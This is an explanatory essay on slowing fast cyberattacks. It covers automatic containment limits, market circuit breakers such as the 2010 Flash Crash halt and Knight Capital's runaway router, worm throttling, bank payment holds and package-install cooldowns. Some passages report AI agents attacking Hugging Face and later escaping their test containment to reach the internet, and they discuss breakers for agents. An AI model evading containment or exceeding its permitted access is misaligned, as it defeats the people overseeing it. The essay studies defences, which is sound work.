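Moore and colleagues concentrated on containment partly because developers in 2003 needed days to write and test a patch, far too long to affect a spreading worm. Machines can now write many patches quickly and cheaply, which weakens that reason. But installing patches is still slow. Thousands of computers remained open to Code-Red six weeks after the outbreak, even though a patch existed.

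### Reading more signals than the attacker

One objection is that automation helps attackers more, because defenders have more to watch. The National Academies point out that an attacker needs only one usable weakness, while defenders must protect every machine and every way in. Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day and employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers, or about 4.7 billion signals per engineer per day (Microsoft, 2026).

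Maschmeyer replies that this kind of work suits AI particularly well. Models are good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data and usually improve with more, so large organisations and security companies gain most. He thinks attackers depend more on creativity and deception, which he considers weaker areas for AI. His main example is Hugging Face, which he says detected the OpenAI agents "almost instantly" because they made so much noise. The timeline of that attack doesn't support this.

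False alarms are a more serious difficulty than the reading itself. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with each other only if about six in seven of their test cases were attacks, whereas nearly everything on a real network is harmless. If 1,000 of a million events were attacks, a detector with the same error rates as their system would catch 961 of them but also raise almost 18,000 false alarms. About 95% of its alarms would be wrong, so no company could let it isolate computers.

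Additional signals can solve this problem. Suppose the defender acts only when two or three detectors agree, and that each detector has the same error rates and makes mistakes unrelated to the others'.

| Detectors that must agree | Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 961 | 17,982 | 5% |
| Two | 924 | 324 | 74% |
| Three | 888 | 6 | 99% |

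Three mediocre detectors together would reach the precision that Microsoft reports, but they would miss 73 more attacks than one detector alone. The defender therefore benefits from having more sensors to read, and an intruder has more to avoid. This advantage depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. Ghanem makes a similar point about AI systems that check each other's code. The chance that two such systems both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots. Three detectors from one supplier might all mistake an administrator's unusual midnight maintenance for an attack, and their agreement would then add very little evidence.

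Faster reading also doesn't help with the other difficulty the National Academies raise, which is coordinating a response across several teams. An automatic defender can act within two minutes only if those teams have agreed beforehand on what it may do.

### The action envelope

Ghanem proposes moving the human decision earlier, to when a responsible person sets the action envelope. The machine carries out actions inside the envelope immediately, and people can stop it at any time and check a sample of its actions afterwards. The machine may not take any action outside the envelope without approval, even if the action cannot wait.

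Reversibility matters most, because staff lose only time on a mistake they can undo. Ghanem also considers how much harm a wrong action would do, how little time there is to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision. He would let a machine isolate a working server only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. A person must always approve changes to the envelope itself, since an attacker who could widen it would control the defender.

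Microsoft's product already has a basic envelope. Customers can exclude groups of devices from automatic containment. They can also exclude individual accounts, but Microsoft advises against this, and an excluded account would be valuable to an intruder. Some machines are too important to isolate but too dangerous to leave alone, such as domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a whole Windows network. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that the software can restrict selected functions of a domain controller instead of cutting it off.

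A hospital might draw up the following envelope.

| Action | May the machine act alone? | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside internet address | Yes | Block ends after one hour |
| Isolate an office computer | Yes | Four hours at most, and no more than 20 computers at once |
| Lock an office worker's account | Yes | The help desk can unlock it by phone |
| Isolate a computer on a ward | Only if another on the ward works | Nurses need access to patient records |
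| Block one computer's access to the records server | Yes, for office computers | Doctors and nurses can still use the server |
| Lock the account of a doctor on duty | No | The doctor may be treating an emergency |
| Shut off the records server | No | The manager on call decides |
| Disconnect infusion pumps or patient monitors | No | Staff must check on the patients first |
| Erase a computer | No | Nobody can undo it |

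Suppose malicious code starts running on a billing clerk's laptop at three in the morning, and the clerk's account then logs in to the records server. The machine isolates the laptop, locks the account and blocks the laptop's access to the server. If this was a mistake, the clerk loses perhaps an hour of work the next day. The machine also phones the manager on call, who must decide whether to shut off the server. An intruder who already has another way into the server can act during this delay. The hospital has accepted that risk because a wrongful shutdown could leave doctors without information about allergies and medication. The limit of 20 computers similarly keeps one wrong judgement from disabling every office at once.

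The defender's accuracy determines which actions it should take without human approval. In the earlier formula for human approval, p is the chance that an alert is real. If p is 99%, waiting for even a perfect approver is worthwhile only when a mistaken action would do more than 99 times the extra harm that the delay is expected to cause. Very few actions on an office computer could meet that condition. If p is 74%, as with two agreeing detectors in the example above, the ratio falls to about three, and many more actions justify human review. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy on its own network rather than rely on a supplier's average, which may come from companies with very different networks. It can run the software for a few months in a mode that only recommends actions, count how many recommendations were right, and then decide what the software may do alone.

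## The case for automatic stops: market halts and software circuit breakers

An action envelope only helps if the machine can roughly identify what is happening, and some events are too fast or too unfamiliar for that. Supporters of circuit breakers argue that in those cases people should stop the system before investigating, then restart it deliberately.

Stock markets have the longest record of using automatic stops. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that the disorder had acted as a crude brake, and recommended planned halts instead of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". US exchanges adopted the first such halts in 1988. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts this history. Exchanges and trading firms wrote it for the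 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous automatic stop paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds during the 2010 Flash Crash. These are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the day's events in a joint report, and Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

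| Time (US Eastern, p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
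| 3:00 | Most shares are back at reasonable prices |

The fund had once needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. This time its program took 20 minutes, because it was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began reselling to one another. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

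The program treated this trading as a sign of demand. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until a minute's volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers. By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini transactions on the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that the fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. A monitor that watched each of these firms separately might therefore have detected nothing unusual. The danger showed up in the price and in the missing buy orders, which is a good argument for circuit breakers that measure the whole system.

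The exchange's software paused trading because the pending orders would have moved the price too far at once. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or a little over half a percent. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders.

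CME Group has an interest in that explanation, but the fund's sales support it. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and some 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The selling had not stopped, so buyers must have returned. Still, this is a single episode, and the price might have turned then anyway. Five seconds is also far too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause mostly gave time to other software and to orders already on their way.

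Other automatic stops made the crash worse. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each pause was sensible by itself, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Sell orders then met placeholder bids that firms had posted only because a rule required them to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

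The futures exchange had stopped everyone in its market at once and kept collecting orders, whereas the share-trading firms stopped one by one while the market continued without them. If a company's security tools each cut connections at their own threshold, its connections could likewise go down one by one while the rest of its systems kept running, even if every tool worked as designed.

### The rules US markets use now

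The market-wide breaker did not trip during the Flash Crash because the Dow fell about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, since the rule didn't allow first-level halts after 2:30 p.m. Exchanges have changed the thresholds several times, usually after an event showed that they were too high or too low.

| Year adopted | First halt | Later halts | Reason for the next change |
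|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12% | 19% | Fixed in points, the thresholds shrank as the market rose |
| 1997 | 5.4% | 8.5% | A modest fall closed the market early that October |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% and 30% | The Flash Crash did not reach 10% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% and 20% | |

The original threshold of 250 points was a 12% fall in 1988 but less than 4% by early 1997. A fixed limit on a growing computer network, such as a maximum number of logins per hour, would become too strict in the same way.

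Under the 2012 rules, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Single shares have price bands. Under the 2015 rules described in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), the band for a large company's share normally extended 5% either side of its average price over the last five minutes, and was twice as wide near the open and the close. No trade could happen outside the band, and if the best offer to buy or sell stayed at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes. The bands restrict trading before they halt it, so a brief error can pass without a halt.

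The last kind of control acts before an order reaches the market. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's or a customer's exposure.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges, malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the malfunction happened.

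A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The old function's check for completed orders no longer worked, so it kept buying and selling, making 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the open, senior staff saw a large position growing in one account. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

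Technicians tried to find the cause before stopping the router, which kept trading while they worked. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, the account passed $2 million within the first second. Enforcing that limit might have caused false halts, since the account also held other positions. But at that pace, a $100 million limit would still have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, at a cost of perhaps $7 million. When harm grows this fast, even a breaker with a roughly chosen threshold can prevent most of it.

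The SEC's rule was already in force. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. An organisation with many security products can make the same mistake if it tests each product but never asks which could stop a runaway system.

### Whether halts calm markets

Showing that a halt calms a whole market is much harder than showing that a firm should be able to stop its own software. The US market-wide breaker had halted trading on only one day before March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days.

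| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The breaker is meant to keep trading orderly while prices adjust to bad news, so the further price falls after every halt don't count against it. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and all S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. The group reported that price swings subsided after trading resumed, but it had no comparable market without a halt, and swings often subside after a turbulent opening. Its members also included the exchanges that run the breaker.

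*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studies the same four halts using difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, and the study finds that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

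China's experience was much worse. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, DW reports, prices reached the 7% limit just one minute after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said that the breaker's negative effect had outweighed the positive, but denied that it was the main reason for the slump. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price changes.

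The US breaker had failed in a similar way on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped after a 4.5% fall, resumed half an hour later, and ended for the day when the fall reached about 7%. In both countries the thresholds were low and close together, and the second closed the market until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

### The magnet effect

Traders rush to sell before an expected halt, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it mathematically. A halt forces investors to keep their shares while news continues to arrive. As the price nears the threshold, fewer investors want to take that risk, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings it even closer to the threshold.

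They tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that price swings grew as the market approached a threshold, and grew faster the closer it came. Trading volume rose too, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. This fits the model, but the effect is hard to separate from ordinary fear. The market nears the threshold only on days when it has already fallen a long way, and prices tend to swing more on such days with or without a breaker.

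Some markets limit how far a single share may move in a day, and these limits can also attract prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that the upper limit's pull became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of its circuit breaker's threshold. This result comes from one of several measures and a small group of shares.

Studies of the March 2020 halts mostly found evidence against a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine halts in six countries and found that in most cases trading slowed and prices became steadier near the threshold. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, by the exchanges' own trade association, reports that US traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect, arguing that prices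 kept falling after the 7% halts and settled at levels unrelated to any threshold.

That argument doesn't address the magnet effect, which concerns what traders do before a halt. March 2020 was also a poor test in the US, since three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening and left little time for a rush. Taken together, the evidence most plausibly suggests that the effect is strong when thresholds are tight and the halt may last until the next day, and modest when a rare 7% fall leads to a 15-minute pause. Hui Chen, the lead author of the model, recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets and would prefer a breaker that responds to direct signs of disorderly trading instead of price alone. He saw no obvious signs of dysfunction before the March 2020 halts and thinks the market would probably have managed without them.

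An intruder who expects to lose access has the same reason to hurry and might start encrypting files early. Markets have to publish their thresholds so that investors know the rules, but a company can keep its thresholds secret and disconnect an intruder without warning.

### When one halt leads to another

On 24 August 2015, the price bands for single securities triggered 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These products are mainly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share. The affected products were halted more than three times each on average, so trading often resumed before the problem had gone away.

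Part of the cause was another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's own protections against a sell-off, which delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Without those prices, traders could not tell what a fund was worth. These delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all of those shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that had lost the most outstanding orders were five times as likely as those that had lost the fewest.

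Computer networks have many dependencies of this kind. If a breaker isolates the server that checks logins, every system that relies on it may report failures, and those failures may trip more breakers. Designers of network breakers should therefore consider what depends on the part a breaker stops.

### The software pattern

Programmers have used circuit breakers for years to keep one failing service from bringing down others. The breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. It has three states, with names borrowed from electrical switches.

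- *Closed*: requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures.
- *Open*: after too many failures, the breaker rejects every request immediately, for a fixed time.
- *Half-open*: when that time is over, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

Suppose an online shop can handle 200 requests at once and sends 20 a second to a payment service. The service stops answering, and each request waits 30 seconds before timing out. After 10 seconds, waiting requests fill all 200 places, and customers can't even browse. A breaker would not help, because it records the first failure only after 30 seconds. If requests time out after 2 seconds, however, they fill no more than 40 places. A breaker that opens after 20 failures in a row then does so about 3 seconds after the fault begins, and the rest of the shop keeps working. Detection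 time matters here, as it does in Schwartau's formula.

The half-open state is the most useful part of the pattern for security, because it makes the restart gradual. A file server could block an account that changes 500 files in a minute, and later let it write to a single folder while staff watch. Passing this test is weaker evidence than it would be for a broken payment service, because an intruder can behave well during the test and resume the attack when the breaker closes. Staff therefore need other grounds for closing the breaker, such as having replaced the account's password and checked the machine it was using.

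### Breakers for AI agents

AI agents that trade shares already face some of these controls, because the SEC's rule limits the orders a broker sends to an exchange, whatever software or person produced them. Operators could apply the same design to agents that buy goods or run code. They could cap how much money the agents spend or how many outside computers they contact in an hour, and enforce the cap in a gateway the agents cannot change.

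The cap should cover all of an operator's agents together. In the attack on Hugging Face, the average agent did so little that a limit on each one might not have stopped them. In a market where many owners' agents trade with one another, even a cap on each owner could fail, because traders may behave as usual during a crash, as the fast traders did throughout the 2010 Flash Crash. Such a market would also need a breaker tied to its prices or outstanding orders.

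A careless restart is also dangerous with agents, because they can look for another way around an obstacle. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet the day after testing resumed in July 2026. A breaker would have needed to stay open until staff had found out how the agents escaped the first time.

### What a network needs that a market already has

The market-wide breaker uses an unusually good signal, the S&P 500, which updates every second from the prices of 500 companies. The index fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The MWCB Working Group rejected using a single traded product, such as the E-mini, because a brief shortage of buyers could distort its price and cause a false halt.

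No single metric signals that an intruder has entered a network. Some damage can be measured, such as the amount of data leaving a company or the number of files changed per minute, but it appears late in an attack. At Capita, a breaker on outgoing data might have limited the theft, but it would have tripped only a week after the intruder took over an administrator account. Breakers are therefore best suited to limiting the final harm, while the earlier steps of an intrusion still require detection and judgement.

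Market rules also establish who may halt trading. They bind every US stock exchange, and staff of the exchanges and regulators were already on a conference call before each halt in March 2020. Even so, CME staff had to halt futures manually and did so about a minute late, and by then some 4,400 contracts had traded. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, notes that the coordinated rules don't apply outside regular trading hours. A company that relies on a particular manager to order a halt has the same weakness at night, and an attacker can choose to strike then. The company also has to decide in advance which links to suppliers and cloud services it may cut, because no regulator has written a common rule for them.

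Markets have their greatest advantage over company networks in restarting. Exchanges reopen through auctions that they hold every day, and the industry tests the market-wide breaker four times a year. Reopening in March 2020 was fastest after the fourth halt, which the working group attributes partly to practice. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, but a company cannot undo the theft of its data. A pause in trading also gives buyers a chance to return on their own. A pause brings no similar recovery in a network, where an intruder's stolen passwords still work afterwards unless someone has used the time to replace them.

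## The case for deliberate delay: rate limits, holds and waiting periods

Deliberate friction applies all the time, unlike a circuit breaker, so it slows an attack that no one has noticed yet. The case for it is that fast attackers do in seconds what honest users spread over hours or days, such as contacting thousands of unfamiliar computers or emptying a savings account. A limit set between those two speeds barely slows honest users and removes most of the attacker's advantage from speed.

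Delay helps only after an attack is detected, however, so a delay that nobody uses to find the attack merely postpones the harm. Supporters of delay rely on different means of detection. The best-known rate limit on worms raises its own alarm, while banks that hold payments count on the victim to reconsider. Programmers who wait before installing new software depend on other people to find the malicious versions first.

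### Williamson's virus throttle

*Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper by Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard in Bristol, starts from the observation that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, whereas a healthy one contacts few new machines and keeps returning to the same ones. Williamson told ITBusiness.ca that he began the work around the time of the Code-Red and Nimda worms of 2001, which spread much faster than anything before them.

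*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that runs on each computer and checks every attempt to open an outgoing connection.

- If the destination is on a list of the five most recent contacts, the connection goes through at once.
- If the destination is new and the list has a free place, the connection also goes through, and the destination joins the list.
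- If the list is full, the request waits in a queue.
- Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, and that destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting, the throttle just drops the oldest contact to free a place.
- If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections from that computer.

A legitimate program that contacts a few new machines at once waits a second or two. A worm that tries s new machines per second adds s requests to the queue each second while only one leaves, so a 100-request queue fills after about 100/(s − 1) seconds. In tests, the measured times were reasonably close to this estimate at low speeds.

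| Worm | Attempts per second | Calculated time to cut-off (seconds) | Measured time (seconds) | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 | 5.44 | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 | 2.34 | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The faster worms hit the limit sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent their attempts in bursts and the throttle counted repeated attempts separately. The throttle detected and contained both real worms in well under a second. It didn't rely on recognizing their code, so it would have worked just as well against a worm that rewrote itself for every victim.

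The throttle protects other computers from the one it runs on, which can still catch the worm. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a closed network of 16 vulnerable machines, where it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same period and still hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread at all.

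False alarms seemed rare. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no slowdown, and when the team replayed traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. These were preliminary trials at the company that invented the throttle, and they reflect how office computers were used in 2003. A web page today may load material from dozens of servers, so a list of five contacts would be too short. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applied the same idea to email, where a virus also sends messages faster than people do and to more varied addresses.

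### The arithmetic of a slower worm

The epidemic model that Moore and colleagues used for Code-Red gives the early doubling time of a worm that picks addresses at random:

doubling time = ln 2 / (s × v)

where s is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second and v is the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Twycross and Williamson put the number of machines that SQL Slammer infected at 75,000. Out of 2³² addresses, that makes v about 0.0000175. At 4,000 scans per second, infections double every 10 seconds. At one scan per second, they double every 11 hours.

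Starting from a single machine, the worm needs about 16 doubling times to infect half of the vulnerable machines. The fast worm does this in less than three minutes. The slow worm, which stays within the throttle's limit so that the queue never fills, takes more than a week, leaving people plenty of time to discuss the problem and install a patch. If the slow worm ignored the limit, the throttle would cut off its machine almost immediately.

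These figures assume a throttle on every machine. If only some have one, the unthrottled machines do nearly all the scanning, and the growth rate depends on the average scanning rate across all machines.

| Share of machines throttled | Average scans per second | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 10 seconds |
| 50% | 2,000 | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 401 | 99 seconds |
| 99% | 41 | 16 minutes |
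| 99.9% | 5 | 2.2 hours |
| 100% | 1 | 11 hours |

Throttling half the machines only halves the growth rate, which doesn't help a human responder. Even with 99% of machines throttled, the doubling time is only 16 minutes. Because throttling inconveniences a machine's owner and benefits other people, voluntary adoption was never likely to reach that level, so operating systems would have to ship with the throttle switched on.

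A rate limit gives little protection against an attacker who has a list of vulnerable machines. Every attempt finds a target, so v is close to one, and at one contact per second the infection doubles every 0.7 seconds. It would reach half of the 75,000 machines in about 11 seconds without exceeding the limit. The problem is milder in small networks. If 16 of 256 addresses are vulnerable, a worm that makes one attempt per second doubles every 11 seconds.

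A human intruder, or an AI agent acting like one, may need to reach only a handful of machines, and can do that even when limited to one new connection per second. Rate limits therefore work best on things the attacker needs in bulk. Capita lost nearly a terabyte of data in two days. If its network had allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to unfamiliar destinations, the same theft would have taken about 100 days. Backups and other large transfers would need exemptions, which the intruder would look for.

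Attackers can also study the throttle. *A Randomized Defence of Virus Throttling* (Mowbray, Ananthanarayanan and Joseph, 2008) considered an attack on the throttling built into one network device. It found that choosing at random among several responses worked better than always using any one of them, presumably because the attacker then had no fixed rule to plan around.

### Holding payments

Instant payments help fraudsters much as fast connections help worms. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money. Because the customer is genuine and uses the right password, checks for intruders don't detect the fraud, and the money may have moved on before the victim realises what has happened.

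Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to a further 72 hours, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The bank must have found reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, and it must need the time to question the customer or someone else who can help. The delay may last no longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Banks don't have to use this power, according to the financial regulator, the FCA (2024). The hold gives a bank time to respond once it suspects fraud, but does nothing about fraud it fails to suspect.

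Singapore's hold applies whether or not the bank suspects fraud. Since 15 October 2025, if more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within 24 hours, the bank rejects the transfer or holds it for 24 hours so that the customer can cancel. OCBC's *Safety and Security* states that the bank's customers cannot opt out. Fintech News Singapore reports that regulators call the pause a "cognitive break". Scammers hurry and frighten their victims, and a day's wait gives victims time to calm down or talk to a relative, which is supposed to help them detect the fraud.

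A patient thief can still empty an account without crossing the threshold. From an account with S$200,000, the thief could take S$100,000 on the first day, S$50,000 on the second and S$25,000 on the third, never more than half the balance. The remaining S$25,000 is below the S$50,000 minimum, so the thief could then take it all at once. The victim has a few more days to notice the theft, but loses half the savings on the first day.

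The rule also delays honest customers. According to DollarsAndSense's *How Long Will It Take To Transfer S$1 million*, moving a large sum can now take at least a few days, although standing payments are exempt. In letters to a newspaper, one customer objected to a hold on money going to their own account at another bank. The banks and the central bank replied that they were refining the measure, Fintech News Singapore reports. The central bank acknowledged in ABS's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025) that customers may face delays with larger transactions.

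The published results don't show how well the hold works, because they predate it. finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* (2025) reports that scam cases fell by 26% in the first half of 2025 and that the banks' measures averted $78 million in losses in the first seven months. A fair test would count how many customers cancelled held transfers, and how many let them go ahead and later reported a fraud.

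Singapore also delays new access, which is closer to what a computer network needs. Under guidelines from October 2024, a customer who activates a digital security token, the tool that approves transactions, must wait 12 hours before using it for certain activities, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. The wait also applies to a thief who registers a token with stolen details, which gives the real customer half a day to object. A similar wait for new administrator accounts would not have helped at Capita, where the intruder used an existing account.

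In a November 2026 draft, India's central bank proposed letting customers name someone they trust, who would have an hour to approve any transfer above a limit the customer has set. Customers could also press a "stop switch" that blocks all further payments from the account, as Gupta (2026) reports in *RBI proposes 'Stop Switch' to block digital banking debits instantly*. The trusted person addresses a weakness in the Singapore scheme, under which a victim who still believes the swindler after 24 hours loses the money anyway. A friend who isn't on the phone with the swindler is more likely to recognize the fraud.

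Another proposal covers mule accounts, which are other people's accounts that fraudsters use to collect money. Banks could immediately hold suspect sums and give the account holder 20 days to explain them, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) reports that the central bank is also considering delayed credit, in which the recipient gets the money later.

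### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs include packages that other people wrote and published in open registries, such as npm for JavaScript. Developers often let software fetch new versions automatically. An attacker who steals a package author's password can therefore publish a malicious version and reach thousands of companies without attacking any of them directly. In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions stayed online for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. That was a quick response, but update tools can pick up a new version within minutes.

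The proposed defence is a *cooldown*, a rule that makes tools ignore any package version released in the last few days. The programmer William Woodruff argued for it in November 2025. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Seth Larson wanted every tool to offer a cooldown, to bring responses to autonomous attacks "back into the realm of human intervention".

Schwartau's inequality P > D + R fits this case unusually well. P is the waiting period, and D + R is the time until someone has found the malicious version and the registry has removed it. The defender can choose P, unlike the protection time of a firewall, and D + R has now been measured reasonably well. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The attackers had published 41 malicious versions, which stayed online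 for a median of 3.1 hours. The paper also examines 4,229 malicious versions listed in public warnings about npm packages.

| Waiting period | Malicious versions kept out, of 41 | Share of 4,229 versions with a public warning in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The remaining one of the 41 versions has no known removal time. The last column is probably a better guide for a typical user, because the reconstructed attacks were well documented and many hit popular, widely watched packages. Both columns include only attacks that someone eventually discovered, so they overstate the cooldown's benefit by an unknown amount. Most of the benefit comes in the first day. Extending the wait to a week covers 4 more of the 41 versions and another 7 percentage points of the larger set.

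Santos-Grueiro compared the one-day wait with a more sophisticated check, which refuses a version if it carries weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. The check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, but the attackers could have passed it in 15 of those cases by adding proof of their own. It also stopped 1.6% of the most popular packages from installing, mostly because of a single legitimate security fix. The one-day wait caught more than twice as many attacks based only on a version's age. It missed five that the check caught, so a cautious company could use both.

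Adoption of waiting periods was slow while they were optional. GitHub added a waiting-period setting in July 2025 to Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to developers. Willison notes that the package managers pnpm and Yarn added one that September. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, checked 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had adopted its setting by the end of April 2026. The usual wait was seven days. Warnings from automated code checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security.

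Suppliers have since changed the defaults. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Version 11 of pnpm waits one day, though by default it still installs a newer version if no older one fits.

### If everybody waits

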